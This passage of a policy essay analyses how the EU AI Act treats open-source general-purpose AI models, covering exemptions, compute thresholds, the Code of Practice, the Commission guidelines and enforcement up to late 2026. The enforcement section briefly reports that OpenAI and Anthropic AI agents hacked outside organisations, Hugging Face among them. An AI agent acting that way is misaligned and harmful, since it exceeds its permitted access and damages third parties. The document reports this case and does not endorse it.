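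They also lost a sentence that the April signatories had called "essential". The March draft stated that publishing on an open repository did not count as placing on the market, which would have kept many developers outside the law. The final recital states only that such publication is not in itself monetisation, which keeps those developers eligible for the exemption but does not place them outside the law.

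### Three models under the final text

Imagine that a university group trains a language model with 2 × 10^23 operations and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions under a permissive licence. A start-up then sells the same model to large customers. Meanwhile, a technology company gives away a much bigger model that it trained with more than 10^25 operations. If all three count as GPAI providers, their duties are as follows:

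| Duty | Free model | Same model, sold | Free model above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The university group might have no obligations under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider places a model on the market only by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, though that supply can be free of charge. The group could argue that its release was not commercial. Parliament's sentence on open repositories, which the final Act omits, would have made this argument much easier.

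The start-up has an argument too, though a weaker one. Free and open-source licences allow people to sell copies, and Article 53(2) does not mention a price. The price test appears only in recital 103, which is not binding. A court would probably follow the recital, since legislators wrote it for this purpose.

The big company cannot gain a comparable exemption through its licence. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one), so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold for the upper tier after about 17 trillion tokens. The projects that the April letter defended were far below that threshold. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly one five-hundredth of it.

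### Whether powerful models should be open at all

The letter's greatest weakness is that it did not discuss what happens when an open model turns out to be dangerous and its developer cannot recall it. This omission matters more as open models improve. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), writing for a European news site in April, reports that open models are closing the performance gap with proprietary ones and that anyone can download them once they are published.

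In September 2023, Law and Krier (2023), two policy researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* that regulators should leave existing open models alone but build the capacity to test future ones for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Authorities would restrict only models that were "demonstrably more complex, capable, and dangerous". Google sells access to closed models, so its employees have an interest in this debate, but the proposal would have placed no burden on EleutherAI at the time.

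The letter is partly compatible with this. Its signatories accepted that general-purpose AI warrants "careful regulatory scrutiny", and outside researchers can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But they can do so only after its release, too late for a bad result to stop anyone from copying the weights. The final Act moves towards what Law and Krier wanted by requiring evaluations of models with systemic risk, although it presumes that risk based on computing power rather than demonstrated capability.

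Hacker (2023), a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), went much further in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. He argued that fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in a thousand products, and he wanted minimum standards for open models at or above 10^24 operations. He also recommended a ban on releasing the weights of strong models, "such as" those at 10^23, because users can easily remove the safety features from a downloaded model. Developers would have to offer hosted access instead. The two proposals are hard to reconcile, because a ban starting at 10^23 would leave no open models at 10^24 for the standards to cover.

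The ban would have spared every Pythia model, but it would have caught an open model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. That is a very low threshold for such a drastic measure. Hacker also cited an estimate that compliance costs only about 1% of total development costs for models around 10^24. This is persuasive for a company, but less so for a volunteer group that trains on donated computers and would still have to pay for lawyers. The letter does not address his point about safety features, which is the best argument for checks before release. He could not name an open model above the Act's 10^25 threshold in December 2023, so the loss of the exemption above it mostly affected future models.

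One objection came from inside the coalition. Six days after the deal, Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) criticised legislators for adding an open-source exemption to tiered duties that did not need one. An open model below the upper tier could have less documentation than a closed competitor. This would reward developers who choose an open licence to avoid paperwork, although well-run open-source projects normally have good documentation. Open Future wanted to keep the exemption for AI systems and drop it for models.

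In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) similarly criticises the exemption for systems, arguing that the Act encourages "openish" systems because it does not define open-source ones precisely. The April letter was based on the assumption that an open licence brings transparency, which was true of the letter's own examples but not of every model that would qualify. The Act's main safeguard against this is the public summary of training content, whose value depends on how much detail the Commission's AI Office requires in the template.

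## Applying the AI Act to open models, 2024–2026

The AI Act left many details to documents that officials and outside experts still had to write. *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source*, a post OpenForum Europe (OFE) published on 1 April 2025, explained these to developers. The writer uses "I" once, but the byline names only OFE, so the post represents the organisation's view and nothing ties it to Carlberg personally.

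The post's good news concerned the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that GPAI providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Providers who don't follow it have to prove compliance another way, and they may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Open-source projects could not have followed the first two drafts of the Code, so those drafts would have put them at a disadvantage.

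### Use restrictions in the Code of Practice

Those drafts would have made developers restrict what people do with their models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, they required an acceptable use policy (a list of what users may and may not do) in the Code's transparency part and a ban on uses that infringe copyright in its copyright part.

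A free and open-source licence permits use for any purpose, and rule 6 of the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. If a developer tries to comply with the Code by writing the ban on copyright infringement into the licence, users who break it can lose the right to run the model, in addition to any liability under copyright law. The licence would also no longer be open source by the OSI's definition, and the developer might lose the Act's open-source exemption.

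The OSI added that the restrictions were unenforceable because a downstream user could remove or ignore them. This is true, but it also helps the other side, because Hacker's case for checks before release depends on the same fact.

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, fixed both problems. The copyright ban no longer applied to models under free and open-source licences, and a developer could enter "none exists" for the acceptable use policy on the transparency form. The copyright change mattered more because every provider needs a copyright policy, while most open models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from the documentation duties that the form serves.

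The OSI has a better documented claim to this success than OFE. It applied to join the drafting in August 2024 and objected in the first round of feedback. When the second draft was no better, it wrote to the chairs with "like-minded organizations". The OSI does not name these organizations, so OFE may have been one of them, but OFE reports the changes in its post without claiming credit.

The final Code of July 2025 kept the option of having no acceptable use policy. On copyright, it replaced the exemption with a mild duty for developers of open-source models, who must warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited but need not change the licence. This solves the licensing problem, although a warning will not stop anyone who intends to infringe.

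Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act were much less happy with the third draft. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The open-source fixes were in a different part of the Code and did not cause the problem they saw.

### Why OFE cared more about standards

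OFE thought that harmonised standards "might be the most consequential" of the documents still to come. In EU law, these are mostly instructions for complying with legislation. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply, whereas following the Code only helps it argue that it does. The Commission also regards the Code as a stopgap until standards exist.

Three recognised bodies, CEN, Cenelec and ETSI, usually draft these standards at the Commission's request. OFE wanted people who understand open source to take part, so that the procedures would not conflict with open-source licences or business models. If a standard required developers to list everyone who uses their model, a company with customer accounts could comply easily, but a project whose users pass copies to each other could not. The worry is credible because the Code's drafters removed requirements that open-source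 developers could not meet only after two rounds of drafting.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the EU's regulation on standardisation. The Commission wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four and let other organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It requested the first AI Act standards in 2023, so at the current six-year average they would arrive in 2029.

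OFE welcomed the proposal the next day. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expected open-source organisations and communities to benefit significantly and argued that the present system adapts poorly to software. OFE had prepared for the reform by holding a series of talks between open-source and standards experts as part of StandICT, an EU-funded project. Carlberg had left OFE by the time of this comment, so it represents OFE under his successor.

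*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, closely follows OFE's comment and gives more detail. ΕΕΛΛΑΚSays the opening to bodies beyond the recognised three may be the most important change, because many of the main software standards come from such bodies. It is warier of "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can use when no harmonised standard is available, and wants them to remain a last resort. It also points out that another pending bill contains a different procedure for them, which could fragment the system. The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal, so it does not yet help anyone drafting AI standards.

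### What the Commission counts as open source

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Small projects get the most relief from a compute threshold that applies regardless of licence. The Commission will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because several of the models below 10^23 were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. Pythia, the best example in the April 2023 letter, is probably outside the rules for general-purpose models, because even its largest model is well below the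 new threshold.

For models above that threshold, the exemption depends on what the developer allows and what it charges for:

| | Keeps the exemption | Loses the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free download, with identity checks that do not unfairly discriminate | Payment for access |
| Licence | Credit to the developer, sharing on the same terms, proportionate safety terms | Research-only or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, an extra licence above a number of users |
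| Paid services | Optional support, plug-ins or premium versions | Support that users must buy, or without which the model does not work |
| Hosting | Hosting that is not the only way to get the model | Only on the developer's own platform, with fees or advertising |
| Personal data | Processing strictly for the model's security, without financial gain | Other processing as a condition of access |

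The Commission's position on paid support is more favourable to open-source businesses than recital 103 appeared to be. A start-up can give its model away and sell optional support for it. The Commission was stricter than the recital on personal data, since the recital also allowed processing for compatibility and interoperability. Developers must also publish enough about the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements for others to use it.

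A licence must generally permit any use, but it can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A developer could forbid the use of a model to design weapons and keep the exemption, although the OSI would not call the licence open source. These restrictions are optional, whereas the early Code would have required them. I don't expect them to add much safety, since a licence is unlikely to deter people who want to build weapons.

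### The dispute over mislabelled models

Three months before the guidelines appeared, 31 members of Parliament asked the Commission to settle which models count as open source. The OSI hosts their letter on its website but did not sign it. The signatories include Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament. CADE's *EU lawmakers urge strict definition of open source AI* describes the signatories as progressives, although two belong to the centre-right European People's Party.

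In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues objected to "a handful of very large AI companies" that call their models open source while restricting their use. They gave the example of Meta's Llama, whose licence prohibited using the model to train other AI systems and required developers to negotiate a special licence if their Llama-based products became very successful. The signatories also complained that such companies withhold code and information about training data, which smaller firms need to judge bias, copyright and data protection risks. They wanted the Commission to rule that these models are not open source under the Act.

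The OSI agrees and campaigns against what it calls "openwashing". Meta argues that older definitions of open source do not fit AI models and that no single definition has replaced them. This argument has some merit, because a licence that restricts only a few giant competitors leaves nearly everyone else free to study and adapt the model. That is a good reason to value open-weight models but a weaker one to exempt their developers from paperwork, since a company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford to document it.

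The guidelines gave the signatories much of what they wanted on licences. The Commission named no company, but its list of disqualifying terms includes requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users. A ban on using a model to train other models is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule against use restrictions. The signatories got less on training data, where the public summary is still the only disclosure the Act requires from every model provider.

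The open-source label matters less than the letter suggests. A provider that loses the exemption can still publish the model, though with more paperwork, and the label makes no difference for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25, so it would not qualify for the exemption under any licence. OFE's post, published nine days before the letter, does not discuss the dispute.

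### Enforcement by late 2026

GPAI providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect.

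The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office expected providers to have their documentation ready and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions. Mätzler founded a firm that represents GPAI providers, so he has first-hand knowledge but also an interest in providers taking the requests seriously. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

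The known cases do not concern open models. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One of the victims was Hugging Face, which had signed the April 2023 letter with OFE. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups wrote to the European Council, urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

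No public report describes enforcement against the provider of an open model. That is weak evidence of leniency toward open models, because Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and some of those providers may have published open weights. Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

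EU agencies are testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) connects these tests with the EU's plans for cyber defence. French MEP Leila Chaibi has questioned whether EU rules are sufficient for the open models that developers in China and elsewhere could produce within six to twelve months, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Her doubt is reasonable, since a recall order does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

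The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the AI or digital omnibus. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main changes:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.
- Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material.

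The list contains no change to the exemption for open GPAI models. The new ban does apply to open-source systems, because Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under the Act's prohibitions. Someone who releases a "nudifying" app under an open-source licence therefore breaches the Act, just as a company that sells one does.

### Carlberg's case for buying open source

At SUSE, Carlberg has argued more about government procurement than about developers' legal obligations. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission published an EU Open Source Strategy and proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the Commission's *The EU Open Source Strategy*, the strategy is meant to promote European open alternatives to proprietary products from outside the EU.

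Carlberg responded on 16 June in a post on SUSE's website, *The New EU Open Source Strategy is the Best in the World*. It carries his byline, but he writes as "we" and presents suggestions that SUSE had sent to the Commission at its request. He argues that Europe already has alternatives to the dominant vendors but lacks coordinated demand. He says no single authority wants to pay the full cost of switching first, because the benefits are slow and spread across everyone. If many authorities bought to the same open standards at the same time, European suppliers would have a market worth investing in.

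He wants the Commission to start by applying an "Open Source First" assessment to its own purchases, without waiting for the new law. The standards it requires when buying should, in his view, be royalty-free and usable in open-source software. He wants governments to set measurable purchasing targets and track how quickly they could leave a vendor. He also wants the EU's planned catalogue of open-source solutions to list complete products, each with evidence that a buyer can get commercial support.

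This last request would suit SUSE, which sells supported versions of open-source software. A volunteer project without a company behind it could not meet the condition. Carlberg is open about the commercial side and promises that SUSE will invest if the demand comes. His reasoning also follows from the earlier campaigns, because if the law spares volunteers from responsibility for their code, a public body needs someone else to maintain and secure it. As OFE's director in 2023, he argued that companies selling open-source software must be able to stay in business.

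His economic evidence is mixed. He writes that European companies' investment of about €1 billion a year "generates" €65–95 billion, which misreads the 2021 study in a way its abstract makes easy. His better evidence is Frank Nagle's Harvard Business School study of a 2012 French policy that favoured open source in procurement. According to Carlberg, Nagle measured nearly 600,000 additional open-source contributions a year and a 9–18% annual rise in IT-related start-ups. Carlberg admits that nobody has yet measured how governments' switching from proprietary to open-source software affects public budgets and growth, and he asks the Commission to fund such a study.

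Groups that don't sell support contracts want some of the same things. In October the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) criticised the Commission's proposed Public Procurement Act for recognising free software only as a means of innovation. FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) calls for the rights to use, study, share and improve software to guide all public software purchases. FSFE puts the buyer's control over the code first, whereas Carlberg puts more weight on having a supplier who is accountable for it.

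Nummelin Carlberg continued the campaign in July with a post on the European industry's response. In October he turned to the energy grid, citing a recital in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on the danger of manipulation, remote control and sabotage when Europe depends on a few foreign-controlled providers. His June post, the most detailed, does not mention the AI Act or discuss open models. Its claim that European alternatives are ready is about software in general. Applying that claim to AI models would require separate evidence, particularly while EU agencies are testing Chinese models.
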